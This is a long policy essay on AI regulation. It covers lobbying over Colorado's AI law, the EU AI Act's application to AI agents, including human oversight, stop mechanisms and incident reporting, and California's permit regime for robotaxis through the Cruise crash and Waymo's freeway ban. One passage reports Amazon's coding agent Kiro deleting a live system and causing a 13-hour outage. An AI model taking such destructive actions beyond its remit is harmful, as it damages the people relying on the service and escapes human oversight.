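A company that dislikes a state's law can also lobby Congress to override, or "preempt", it. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The vote suggests that the industry does not always get what it wants.

The White House order of December 2025 tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration turned to lawsuits. The Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, has since proposed a policy statement suggesting that federal law may override even Colorado's reduced act, according to Mondaq's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, But The FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026). Threats like these can weaken a law without a court ruling. Rodriguez presented his retreat partly as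 a response to an administration that had "decided to go a different direction".

Companies are also spending on elections. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political committee that launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million and opposes strict state AI laws. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, an opposing group that favours AI safeguards. The number of a committee's candidates who win is a poor measure of its influence, because committees tend to back likely winners and because the count leaves out legislators who drop a bill for fear of facing such a committee.

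Anthropic funded the side that wants more regulation, but its own draft law disappointed many people on that side. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already in Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The government could have blocked a model only by persuading a court that a catastrophe was imminent, and outside evaluators would have needed no licence. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, whereas the three main proposals in Congress to regulate the most advanced AI would leave stronger state laws in place. Anthropic said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. For deployers, the override is the most important provision, because states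 and cities have written much of the American law aimed specifically at them.

### The case for the lobbyists

Legislators needed much of what the lobbyists told them. The House received the 2024 bill on 3 May and passed it on 8 May. With five days and a small staff, a legislator would need a hospital to explain which of its programs affect decisions about patients. Wei and colleagues write that some industry participation is inevitable and desirable because it brings technical expertise.

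The 2024 text was also too broad. Its definition of a substantial factor covered "any content" from an AI system that a firm used as a basis for a decision. A loan officer who relied on an AI summary of an applicant's letter could have brought the bank under the whole act. The replacement excludes tools that only summarise or organise information for a person, unless they produce a score, ranking or other inference that affects the outcome. This is a sensible change, and people who use the software every day were well placed to suggest it.

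*Colorado's Landmark AI Legislation Would Create Significant Compliance Burden* (2024), by Littler, a law firm that represents employers, warned that the right to appeal could overwhelm a company's hiring. If a company rejected 1,000 applicants for one job and a fifth of them appealed, handling the appeals at 15 minutes each would take 50 hours of staff time. Companies had reasons to exaggerate such costs, and at least one technology firm that moved to Florida had named the AI law among its concerns. But some consumer advocates also criticised the act, and labour opposed it at first.

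*Law Proofing the Future* argues more generally that existing law on fraud, injury and contracts can deal with new technology, and that special statutes tend to protect the large companies that help write them. On this view, Colorado reduced the danger of capture by repealing most of its act, because Google can afford a compliance department that a start-up cannot. The replacement partly follows this approach by leaving discrimination to existing law. But existing law depends on victims who can show what happened to them, and New York's rejected applicants usually could not. Colorado's new notices will help, although nobody has to produce the figures that a discrimination case would need.

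Supporters of the replacement can also cite the votes and the range of groups behind it. Adam Fox of the Colorado Consumer Health Initiative, who sat on the work group, said all sides had made concessions. That deserves some weight, but by May 2026 the consumer groups had little reason to hold out for more, because the attorney general had already agreed not to enforce the old act while xAI's challenge was pending.

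### Telling persuasion from capture

The result would count as capture under Wei and colleagues' definition only if industry pressure caused the change and the change harmed the public, and nobody has yet shown either.

The best evidence of why the law changed would be the work group's successive drafts and minutes, and records of what each lobbying client spent. If a hospital got the impact assessment removed by showing that it duplicated the hospital's existing paperwork, that was persuasion. The case for capture would be much stronger if the assessment was removed because companies threatened to leave the state or to fund a legislator's opponent. Outsiders can see what changed, but they can't tell why because the meetings were partly closed.

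The pattern of changes offers a weaker test. If businesses mainly persuaded legislators that parts of the act were faulty, we would expect the legislature to have repaired those parts. It roughly did so with the definition of a substantial factor and the right to appeal. The yearly review and the 90-day report are harder to explain this way, because the legislature deleted them when it could have simplified them. Fear of the federal lawsuit is another possible reason for the deletions, since the Justice Department attacked both the duty on discrimination and the required disclosures. Yet the replacement kept the disclosures to consumers and dropped the ones to the attorney general, who could have acted on them.

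Evidence of harm would have to come from the decisions themselves, for example from comparing refusal rates for different groups at firms that still test their systems and firms that have stopped. The new act does not require anyone to collect this evidence. It does require the attorney general to report each January, from 2028, on the number of cases brought and grace periods offered. But the subsection that contains both this duty and the grace period expires on 1 January 2030, so the legislature can count on only two reports.

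## The EU AI Act and AI agents

The European Union's AI Act covers many of the same decisions as Colorado's repealed law, including hiring, lending and access to public benefits. EU legislators have kept their act, but in July 2026 they postponed its main duties on deployers until December 2027. They wrote most of it before AI agents came into wide use. *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) concludes that the act applies to agents in principle but falls short in practice.

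### Sorting AI by intended use

The Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. The European Commission's *AI Act*, a public guide to the law, lists nine banned practices at the top level, such as social scoring and the use of AI to read employees' emotions. Most of the Act's duties concern the next level, high-risk systems. The third level includes systems such as chatbots, whose developers mainly have to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI. The Act does not regulate most other AI.

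The Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a product, or the safety part of a product, that already needs an outside safety check under EU law, such as the software in a surgical robot. It also treats a system as high-risk if its purpose is listed in Annex III, which covers specific uses, such as sorting CVs or scoring exams, in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. The Commission reviews the list every year and can add uses without a new law.

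Developers classify their own systems without needing an authority's prior approval. They base the classification on the system's "intended purpose", the use they describe in their instructions, marketing and technical documents.

In New York, an employer can avoid the hiring law by giving the software's score less weight than an interview. The EU has mostly closed this loophole. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), human involvement does not change what a system is for, so a tool that ranks applicants stays on the Act's list of high-risk uses even if a recruiter makes every decision. A developer can still exempt a listed system if it does not profile individuals and only does a minor procedural task, improves work a person has finished, looks for patterns in past decisions, or prepares for a person's assessment.

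The invented lender's agent would be high-risk when it approves loans, because judging creditworthiness is on the list. Debt collection is not on the list, so a separate agent bought only to chase repayments would probably fall outside the high-risk class, and the borrower who had eleven calls in a week would get none of the protections that come with it. The answer is less clear if one agent does both jobs. The Commission would treat linked agents as a single system when their actions together serve a high-risk purpose, so that a developer cannot avoid the rules by splitting the work into harmless-looking pieces. Functions that are "genuinely separable" from the decision would stay outside the high-risk class.

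### When a general-purpose agent gets a new job

Many agents have no single purpose. An office assistant that reads email, searches files and fills in forms could also rank job applicants, and its developer can't know in advance which customers will use it that way. Gardhouse and colleagues thought it was unclear whether a developer could keep its agent out of the high-risk class just by describing it as something else.

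The draft guidelines partly settle this. The European Commission would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk if the developer presents it as broadly useful and does not consistently rule out high-risk uses. A line in the terms of service excluding these uses would not be enough if the advertising shows the agent screening applicants. The developer would therefore have to accept the high-risk duties or exclude those uses clearly in every document.

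Suppose the developer of the office assistant consistently excludes hiring from the assistant's intended uses. A manager at a firm of 40 people then gives the assistant 200 CVs and asks for the best ten. Under Article 25 of the Act, a deployer that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the developer's duties, which include managing the system's risks, documenting it and registering it in an EU database. It is unclear whether one typed request counts as such a change, and the Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25. If it does, few managers would realise it, and no authority would find out unless somebody complained.

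The firm would also struggle to get the information it needed. A 2026 amendment requires the original developer to help a deployer in this position by handing over technical documents, describing known failures and giving access for tests. But the duty does not apply if the developer "clearly specified" that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk use. The exclusion that keeps the developer out of the high-risk class therefore also frees it from helping the firm. This is fair between the two companies, since the firm was warned, but the 200 applicants had no part in the firm's decision to ignore the warning.

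Adding a tool can make an agent more dangerous without changing its risk class under the Act. If a firm connects its office assistant to the company bank account, the assistant can lose the firm's money, yet its purpose is still general office work. Gardhouse and colleagues object that the Act ties its strictest duties to purpose, when much of an agent's risk comes from its tools and permissions.

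### Training at work and reading leases

Gardhouse and colleagues give two examples of agents that are hard to classify, the first of which trains employees on the job. The Act lists AI that decides who gets into an "educational or vocational training institution" or evaluates what people have learned there, but it is unclear whether a company training its own staff counts as one.

The draft guidelines clarify part of this. Modulos' *EU AI Act Annex III Draft Guidelines* (2026), a commentary by a company that sells AI compliance tools, reports that the Commission reads the phrase to include adult and continuing education, but the passages it quotes do not settle whether the phrase covers an ordinary employer. The Commission does not treat an agent as high-risk if it gives a trainee feedback and adjusts the difficulty of exercises, but does if it awards the final grade. An agent that coaches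 warehouse staff would therefore not be high-risk under this heading, wherever they work, unless, for example, it also marks the test for a recognised forklift certificate. If managers use its reports to decide promotions, it may fall under the separate heading of employment.

The second example is a legal agent that analyses leases. Gardhouse and colleagues suggest that during a lawsuit its work might resemble evaluating evidence for a judge, which is on the list. The draft guidelines mostly settle this question by excluding tools for the parties and their lawyers, because a landlord's lawyer does not act on behalf of the court. An expert whom the judge appoints may do so. If a developer sold the same agent to both lawyers and court-appointed experts, it could be high-risk because of the experts' use.

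These answers are only the Commission's view, as the guidelines are not binding and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say. Gardhouse and colleagues also cite a March 2023 study in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI. Legislators had not yet agreed the final text, so the share is probably lower now.

### What Article 26 requires of a deployer

Once a system is high-risk, Article 26 sets out what its deployer must do:

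- follow the developer's instructions for use;
- assign oversight to competent, trained people with the authority to act;
- make sure that the data it feeds in are relevant and representative;
- monitor the system, and suspend it if it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights;
- keep the system's logs for at least six months;
- tell people when the system makes or helps to make decisions about them.

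A deployer that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. Some deployers, including public bodies and lenders that score individuals, must also assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before they start using the system. Gardhouse and Oueslati criticise this assessment for leaving out private employers and for being periodic, although an agent's behaviour can change between assessments.

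The duty to use representative input data is poorly suited to agents. The lender's staff can check a spreadsheet of past borrowers before loading it, but an agent gathers much of its own information as it works, from emails, phone calls and websites that nobody at the lender has looked at.

Gardhouse and colleagues find a larger gap in the rules on human oversight. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and to either build in oversight measures or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. The deployer must name competent overseers, but Gardhouse and colleagues argue that Article 26 does not clearly require it to put the developer's measures into practice. If the developer of the lender's agent supplied a screen that held every refused application until a person had looked at it, the lender could, on this reading, switch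 the screen off and still comply, as long as a trained employee watched the agent in some other way.

The gap may be smaller than they suggest. A developer can write the screen into its instructions for use, which deployers must follow. Article 26 also lets deployers decide how to organise their staff to carry out the developer's oversight measures, which implies that they are supposed to carry them out. A court could well read the two provisions together as creating a duty to do so. Until one does, a lender's lawyers can argue that there is no such duty, and neither reading would settle how much checking is enough. A single supervisor could properly review only about 2% of the accounts that the lender's agent handles.

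### Stopping an agent and undoing its work

The Act requires that overseers of a high-risk system can bring it to a halt in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar. This works well for a machine on a factory floor, but Gardhouse and colleagues see two difficulties with agents. Someone has to choose the trigger for an automatic shutdown in advance, which is hard when the agent works in situations that nobody foresaw. A rollback needs a safe earlier state to return to.

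Stopping an agent doesn't undo its earlier actions. If a supervisor stops the lender's agent at noon, it may already have sent 500 loans, reported 40 people to a credit bureau and told a borrower that she will lose her car. The lender can correct its own records, but it can't take back what the agent told the borrower, and it may not recover all the money. Stopping the agent can also cause harm, for example if it has sent a loan but not yet recorded the interest rate it promised.

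The speed of AI agents also makes them harder for people to oversee. Gardhouse and Oueslati describe an incident in December 2025 in which Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, deleted a live system and caused a 13-hour outage in one region of the company's cloud service. To prevent this, a person watching the agent would have had to react between its decision to delete the system and the deletion.

Still, a stop button limits further damage, and deployers can make more of an agent's actions reversible. The lender could hold each payment for an hour and keep the agent from contacting credit bureaus without approval. The Act doesn't prevent a regulator from treating such delays as part of a "safe state". But they would slow down an agent that the lender bought partly for its speed, and a developer that reads the requirement literally could install a button and do nothing more.

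### Finding the cause when several firms are involved

Developers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to the authorities. This duty depends on a causal link between the system and the harm. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that such links are hard to show for agents because the harm may come from a combination of model, tools and settings.

Suppose the lender's agent keeps ringing a borrower who is in hospital, and she suffers a breakdown. The developer trained the model to persist with unfinished tasks. A software firm adapted the model for finance and connected it to a phone system. A data supplier sent an out-of-date file that did not mention her illness, and the lender set the repayment target. Each firm can truthfully say that its own part worked as designed. This is known as the many-hands problem, in which responsibility, control and knowledge are so divided that nobody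 understands the whole process.

The Act gives each role its own duties and relies on information passing down the supply chain. Firms that supply an agent's tools, such as the phone system, have no role of their own in the Act. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the Act leaves these firms' duties mostly to contracts, for which the EU's AI Office may write voluntary model terms. The developer must investigate a serious incident, but no specific rule requires it to report its findings.

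Article 73 makes reporting easier in one respect, since a developer need only establish a "reasonable likelihood" of a link between its AI system and the incident. It must report once it has done so, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. In the hospital case, that should be enough to require a report from the software firm, because its agent made the calls. The authority would learn from the report that something had gone wrong, but probably not which of the four firms should fix it.

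Gardhouse and colleagues suggest that one body, such as the AI Office, pool the information that the Act already requires firms to submit. Reed and colleagues would keep the deployer primarily responsible but give developers and intermediaries duties in proportion to the risk they create and can prevent. Pooling could start sooner because it relies on existing reporting requirements. It would help with the hospital case only if the data supplier and the phone company had information to submit.

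### Who enforces the Act

National market surveillance authorities, which already police product safety, generally enforce the rules on high-risk systems. For a licensed lender, the authority is normally the national financial supervisor. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the rules on general-purpose models. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the 2026 amendment expanded the AI Office's enforcement role. If one company makes both the model and the system that uses it, the AI Office takes over the case.

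The AI Office would therefore usually supervise an agent that OpenAI builds on its own model, while the Dutch authorities would supervise an agent that a Dutch software firm builds on the same model. If the Dutch agent fails because of a flaw in the model, the AI Office and the Dutch authorities have to work together. The AI Office also needs national authorities when officials have to enter the offices of a company that refuses to cooperate.

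The Act gives authorities strong powers. They can demand documents and datasets, inspect premises without notice and, under some conditions, read source code. They can re-examine a system that its developer classed as not high-risk, which New York's enforcers may have no power to do, and they can order a system off the market. Applicants and borrowers can complain to an authority but cannot sue under the Act itself. The Act also exempts research before a product is released, which matters for the agents that AI companies test and use internally.

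### Staff and pay

Gardhouse and colleagues report that the AI Office had 125 staff in late 2025, just short of its goal of 140. The staff count is a year old and predates the office's new tasks. The 125 include lawyers, economists and administrators, and they work in six units, two of which deal with the rules on agents. The independent experts who led the drafting of the code for general-purpose models wanted 100 people in the AI safety unit alone and 200 working on the Act as a whole.

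METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, has about 30 staff and works almost entirely on the risks of advanced agents. Gardhouse and colleagues take this as a sign that the AI Office is too small. The comparison is rough, because METR runs its own experiments, while a regulator can require companies to run theirs. But the office still needs people who can judge the quality of those experiments, and it is competing for them with employers who pay much more.

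| Employer | Base pay for senior technical staff | Top of range compared with the AI Office's |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | $52,000–109,000 | 1.0 |
| UK AI Security Institute | $126,000–175,000 | 1.6 times |
| METR | $200,000–340,000 | 3.1 times |
| Leading AI companies, European offices | $241,000–422,000 | 3.9 times |

The best-paid technical post at the AI Office pays less than the lowest-paid senior technical post at its British counterpart. The gap in take-home pay is smaller, because EU officials pay no national income tax on their salaries. But the company figures leave out shares, which can be worth a great deal. They are also approximate, because they come from salary websites.

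Recruitment and computing power are obstacles as well as money. Gardhouse and colleagues cite reporting that slow recruitment and pressure to balance nationalities have left posts empty, including senior ones. Testing the most capable agents takes large amounts of computing power. The UK institute has priority access to national supercomputers, while the Act does not specify how the AI Office should get computing power.

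The national authorities, which will supervise most deployers, may be in a worse position. A German draft law proposed 100 posts for the national body. Member states were supposed to name their authorities by August 2025, but many of the arrangements came late. According to National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission’s Draft Guidelines*, states were struggling to appoint enforcers in early 2026. The preamble to the 2026 amendment gives the late creation of national bodies as a reason for delay, but does not give the number of late states.

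### Standards and the Code of Practice

The Act states its requirements in broad terms. For instance, a high-risk system must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Technical standards are supposed to turn such phrases into criteria that engineers can test. A firm may comply in another way, but the law presumes that a firm following the official standards has met the requirements those standards cover.

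Two private European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write these standards. Gardhouse and colleagues report that most members of the responsible committee come from industry. Universities and civil society groups may join, but few can afford to or know that they can. Much of the detail of the law therefore depends on unelected people whose employers must obey it. The practical case for this arrangement is that companies employ most of the engineers who know how to test AI systems, and that the EU has long used the same method for other products. If the process fails, the Commission can write binding specifications itself.

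Even finished standards may not set firm limits. Gardhouse and colleagues expect the accuracy standard to describe ways of measuring accuracy without setting a minimum score, much as New York's law requires an impact ratio but sets no minimum. For many agents, an accuracy score would not mean much. An agent that allocates scarce housing has to balance speed, fairness and local priorities, and two reasonable officials could choose different families. Gardhouse and Oueslati want the standards to explain how accuracy applies to open-ended tasks like this.

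General-purpose models have a separate Code of Practice, published in July 2025. It applies to developers, but deployers depend on it because the agents they buy run on these models. Independent experts led the drafting, which took nine months and involved more than a thousand participants. By mid-2026, 24 companies had signed, but Meta had refused. The Code requires developers to assess the dangers of loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. For agents, it lists safeguards, such as ways of identifying them and monitoring incidents, and lets each developer choose the ones it considers suitable.

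Gardhouse and colleagues report concerns that American developers had privileged access near the end of the drafting and too much influence on the text. Oueslati, a co-author, was among those who raised these concerns, so the paper does not independently confirm them. Gardhouse and colleagues also write that following the Code creates a presumption of compliance. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026, only official standards can create that presumption, and the Commission had not yet requested such standards for general-purpose models.

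### The delay to 2027 and 2028

The standards for high-risk systems are also late. The Commission requested them in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one, on how developers should manage quality, and were still working on the others.

In an open letter of July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, called for a two-year pause to give companies more time. That November the European Commission proposed a package of changes called the Digital Omnibus on AI. It argued that consultations had revealed missing standards and guidance, as well as delays in setting up national authorities, all of which could raise compliance costs for businesses and public bodies.

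CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI* explains that, under the Commission's proposal, the high-risk duties for systems on the Annex III list would have begun six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other guidance were available, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest. Legislators dropped the condition and made the latest possible dates the fixed start dates. The duties now apply to listed systems from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that the change took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for listed systems would have begun.

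The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the official reasons in its preamble: standards and national bodies were late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. This argument is reasonable, because a small firm that builds an agent without knowing how an inspector will measure accuracy may spend heavily on the wrong tests. But the standards are optional, so compliance was harder without them but still possible, and some duties hardly need them. A lender, for example, can keep logs and tell borrowers that it uses an agent without a technical standard.

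The delay also rewarded slowness, since industry supplies most members of the committee that missed its deadlines and industry got the extra time. Nobody has shown that companies stalled on purpose, and governments were late as well. Fixed dates at least remove the incentive to hold up the remaining standards, unless companies expect legislators to postpone the duties again.

In the 16 extra months before Article 26 applies, the lender's agent will handle about 1.4 million accounts, at 90,000 a month. Some systems may avoid these duties for longer. The European Commission describes a transitional rule that exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply. Developers often replace the models inside their agents, so how many agents the rule exempts will depend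 on whether a new model counts as a significant change.

The same amendment weakened a duty that applied to every deployer, whether or not its AI system was high-risk. Deployers previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. Now they must only take measures to support that understanding.

### The case that the existing law is enough

Much of the Act already applies. The first eight bans have been in force since February 2025, the rules for general-purpose models since August 2025, and most other provisions since August 2026. The Act's definition of an AI system expressly includes systems with "varying levels of autonomy", so developers cannot argue that agents fall outside it. Gardhouse and colleagues agree that agents are covered, and describe the difficulty as one of "regulatory fit".

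Guidelines can make the AI Act fit agents better without new legislation. In the lease example, the Commission needed only a few sentences to answer most of a question that had looked open. Guidelines could also explain what a safe state means for an agent that sends money, or confirm that deployers must carry out the developer's oversight measures.

The Commission's guidelines come slowly, though. Its deadline for guidelines on classification was 2 February 2026, but it didn't publish a draft until 19 May. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) notes that it took comments until 23 June. Guidelines also can't create duties or supply the staff that national authorities need. The Commission can use them to interpret Article 26, but not to bring toolmakers under the Act or give borrowers a right to sue.

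A second argument is that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, already makes deployers answer for what their agents do. The lender decides why and how to use its borrowers' data, so it is responsible under the GDPR whichever software it buys. Borrowers can ask whether a decision was automated and how it was made, and demand that a person review it. They can also sue for compensation, a right the AI Act does not give them. In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision when a lender relies heavily on it. A lender therefore cannot easily avoid the GDPR's rules on automated decisions by having an employee approve whatever the score suggests.

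In the invented lender's case this is a strong argument, at least until December 2027. It is weaker when an agent does harm without mishandling anyone's personal data. If an agent deletes a company's servers or places ruinous orders with its suppliers, the GDPR may not apply. Many of the GDPR's duties also concern the precautions deployers take, not only the outcomes. Reed and colleagues argue that, in the law more broadly, responsibility for a tool or a human agent usually depends on what the person in charge could foresee, and that an autonomous system's mistakes are hard to foresee. A lender that had tested its agent carefully and still did not expect its mistake would therefore have an arguable defence.

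The GDPR also used to discourage testing agents for bias. To find out whether its agent presses borrowers of foreign origin harder than others, the lender needs data on borrowers' origins, and the GDPR tightly restricts the use of such data. The AI Act originally made an exception only for developers of high-risk systems. The 2026 amendment extends this exception to deployers, under strict safeguards, when the data are necessary to detect and correct bias. The lender may now run the test, but the exception does not oblige it to.

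## Robotaxis in California: permits, tests and withheld information

Under the EU's AI Act, developers classify their own systems, and most can start selling them without asking an authority first. California demands more of robotaxi companies, which must obtain a series of permits before their cars can carry the public without a driver. A robotaxi is an AI agent with one narrow task. The leading company, Waymo, both develops the driving software and runs the service, so the state knows whom to hold responsible. In October 2023 a regulator used its permit powers to take another company, Cruise, off the road in a day. But the regulator had learned the decisive fact about Cruise's crash from a different agency, because Cruise had not pointed it out.

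### Two agencies and three stages

The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) judges whether the vehicles are safe. It has allowed driverless testing and deployment since April 2018 (California State Assembly, *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*, 2026). A company must test its cars first with a safety driver who can take over, then with nobody at the wheel, before it applies to deploy them. Under the latest rules, cars must cover 50,000 test miles in each testing phase and heavy trucks 500,000 (Fredly, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026).

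The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) gives separate permission to carry passengers. According to its *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023), a company with a CPUC permit must send the commission every report that the DMV's rules require. If the DMV suspends the company, its right to carry passengers in driverless cars lapses as well. The commission can also suspend that right on its own.

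On 10 August 2023 the commission allowed Cruise to expand its driverless service in San Francisco. The city had asked the commission to set safety requirements first, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023). The crash happened less than eight weeks later.

### The night of 2 October 2023

Cruise and its majority owner, General Motors, later hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what Cruise's staff had told the authorities. Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with the commission. The lawyers collected more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. They interviewed no regulators, so the report gives the company's side in detail but relies on documents for the agencies' side.

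At about 9:29 p.m. a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing a street in central San Francisco against the signal. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked hard, ran over her and stopped. The car's software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over out of traffic. It dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7 mph, and stopped again with her underneath.

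Cruise contractors reached the scene within 15 minutes. One saw blood and skin two to three car lengths behind the car and photographed the trail. Early news stories blamed the Cruise car and left out the Nissan, and managers spent most of the night trying to correct them. At 1:10 a.m. the head of government affairs suggested opening the company's briefings to regulators with a clip showing the Nissan's part in the accident. Two colleagues objected, and the lawyers found no evidence that anyone showed the clip.

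The car's full 45-second recording, which showed the dragging, was ready at 2:14 a.m., but the system alerted nobody until 6:28 a.m. Meanwhile, an engineer, Matthew Wood, worked out from other data that the car had moved with the woman beneath it, and at 3:45 a.m. he posted this in a chat channel with 77 colleagues. Senior leaders discussed it at a 6:45 a.m. meeting and decided not to change the company's public statement. Press staff kept telling reporters well into the afternoon that the car had stopped immediately after hitting her.

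At 12:40 p.m. engineers asked whether Cruise should ground its fleet until they had fixed the software fault. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer refused, citing the cars' overall safety record. Vogt called the crash an "edge case", meaning an extremely rare event. Cruise's cars kept driving with the fault for three more weeks.

### What each agency learned

Cruise planned to play the full recording to each agency and wait for questions. Notes from a meeting to prepare for the first federal briefing record the deputy general counsel's view that the dragging was the "biggest issue candidly", but nobody raised it in the briefing.

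| Agency | First briefing on 3 October | What it learned about the dragging | When it received the full recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA, the federal vehicle safety agency | 10:30 a.m., online | Nothing; the video kept failing | 1:40 p.m. the same day |
| DMV, with the highway patrol | 11:30 a.m., partly online | Nothing in words; the two sides dispute what the video showed | 13 October |
| CPUC | About 12:30 p.m., by phone | Nothing | 19 October |
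| City transport, police and fire departments | 3:30 p.m., online | Cruise confirmed it when officials asked | Watched it in the meeting |

Wood played the recording from home, and his internet connection kept failing. At the federal briefing he also paused it after the first impact to take questions and, according to at least two people there, never restarted it. Most of the Cruise staff at the DMV briefing remembered playing the full recording, though one did not. The California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) states that the footage ended when the car first stopped. A search of Wood's computer could not settle the question. The commission's analyst swore that Cruise told her the car had stopped immediately and did not offer her any video, but the employee who called her says he did offer it.

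These disputes matter less than they seem to, because nobody from Cruise told the DMV that the car had moved again, whichever video the DMV saw. Two interviewees had heard that a colleague who attended the DMV meeting expressed relief afterwards, and one recalled the phrase "we dodged a bullet".

The written reports left out the dragging as well. Federal rules required a description of events before, during and after the crash. A paralegal drafted Cruise's one-day report for NHTSA without knowing about the dragging, and none of his reviewers added it. His ten-day report stated that there were no updates. At 8:28 a.m. on 3 October, the head of government affairs emailed the DMV's director a summary of the accident that also omitted the dragging. Cruise did not file the DMV's narrative crash form because it understood the form to apply only to cars on a testing permit, and this car had a deployment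 permit. On that reading, a company had to give the DMV less information about a crash once its cars moved from testing to deployment.

The city's officials had watched the recording without interruptions and asked about what they saw. On 6 October *Forbes* published a local politician's statement that the car had dragged the woman. The DMV learned of the second movement from "another government agency", which its order does not name. The DMV asked Cruise for the full recording on 10 October and received it three days later. Overlapping duties, which can look wasteful, helped here because one agency could tell another what it did not know.

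### What the permit made possible

On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's deployment permit and its driverless testing permit. It suspended the deployment permit because, it said, the cars were not safe for the public and Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The order took effect immediately. Cruise could request a hearing within five days, but a request would not have paused the suspension. Passenger service stopped automatically, although Cruise could still test with safety drivers.

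New York's enforcers must prove that an employer broke the hiring law before they can fine it, but with a permit the burden of proof falls on the company. The DMV could act without first convincing a judge, and Cruise had to show that it had corrected the problems before it could return. The department asked what caused the crash, how any fix had been tested, and why Cruise had not shared complete information. Within days Cruise paused its driverless cars nationwide, and it soon recalled all 950 vehicles with the faulty software.

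The fines came later and were much smaller.

- The CPUC collected $112,500, the maximum of $7,500 a day for 15 days of withheld information, as Claims Journal (2024) reports. Cruise had first offered $75,000.
- NHTSA imposed $1.5 million in a settlement that also obliged Cruise to report on its mileage, software updates and traffic violations for at least two years.
- Federal prosecutors obtained a $500,000 criminal fine and a three-year agreement under which they can still prosecute if Cruise breaks its terms.

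The fines add up to about $2.1 million, or roughly $530 for each of Cruise's almost 4,000 employees. Losing the right to operate cost the company far more. According to Fortune (2024), General Motors replaced nearly all of Cruise's management and laid off nearly a quarter of its staff. In December 2024 it stopped funding the robotaxi business.

Quinn Emanuel found poor leadership and bad judgement, but not enough evidence that anyone had set out to mislead regulators. Its best argument is that a company hiding the dragging from the DMV would probably not have sent the full recording to NHTSA the same afternoon. Ten months later, though, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to "impede, obstruct, or influence" its investigation (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence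 A Federal Investigation*). Companies sometimes settle charges they could have fought, so the admission does not establish what each employee intended. The commission did not need to decide anyone's intent, because under its rules a company can mislead it by leaving out essential facts, even unintentionally.

Prosecutors gave Cruise credit for investigating itself and publishing its report. Dan Luu, an engineer who summarised the report, thinks the behaviour it condemns is normal in the technology industry and probably more open than that of most large technology companies. If he is right, regulators of other AI agents should expect less candour than Cruise showed. Few of them could withdraw a permit in response.

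### Waymo and Tesla in 2026

Waymo now runs more than 1,000 robotaxis in Los Angeles alone. It began carrying passengers on California's freeways in November 2025, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. In May 2026 it paused freeway rides after cars drove into construction zones, and in June it recalled more than 3,800 vehicles. It returned to the freeways in July.

The fix did not fully work. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure near Burlingame, and another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic. Nobody was hurt in the construction zone incidents. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from driving on the state's freeways without a human driver until it shows that it has an effective fix.

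The department acted more narrowly than it had with Cruise. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, it changed the terms of Waymo's permit to keep the cars off freeways but still allow them on ordinary streets. A regulator that can only shut a service down may hesitate to act on a near miss, but the department did not have to wait for an injury. Waymo then stopped its freeway rides in other states too, where the order did not apply.

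At the federal level, by contrast, carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet safety standards, and NHTSA investigates and seeks recalls afterwards. It opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab one day after the car's launch in Austin, Texas, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). That is fast for this kind of enforcement, but the cars were already on the road.

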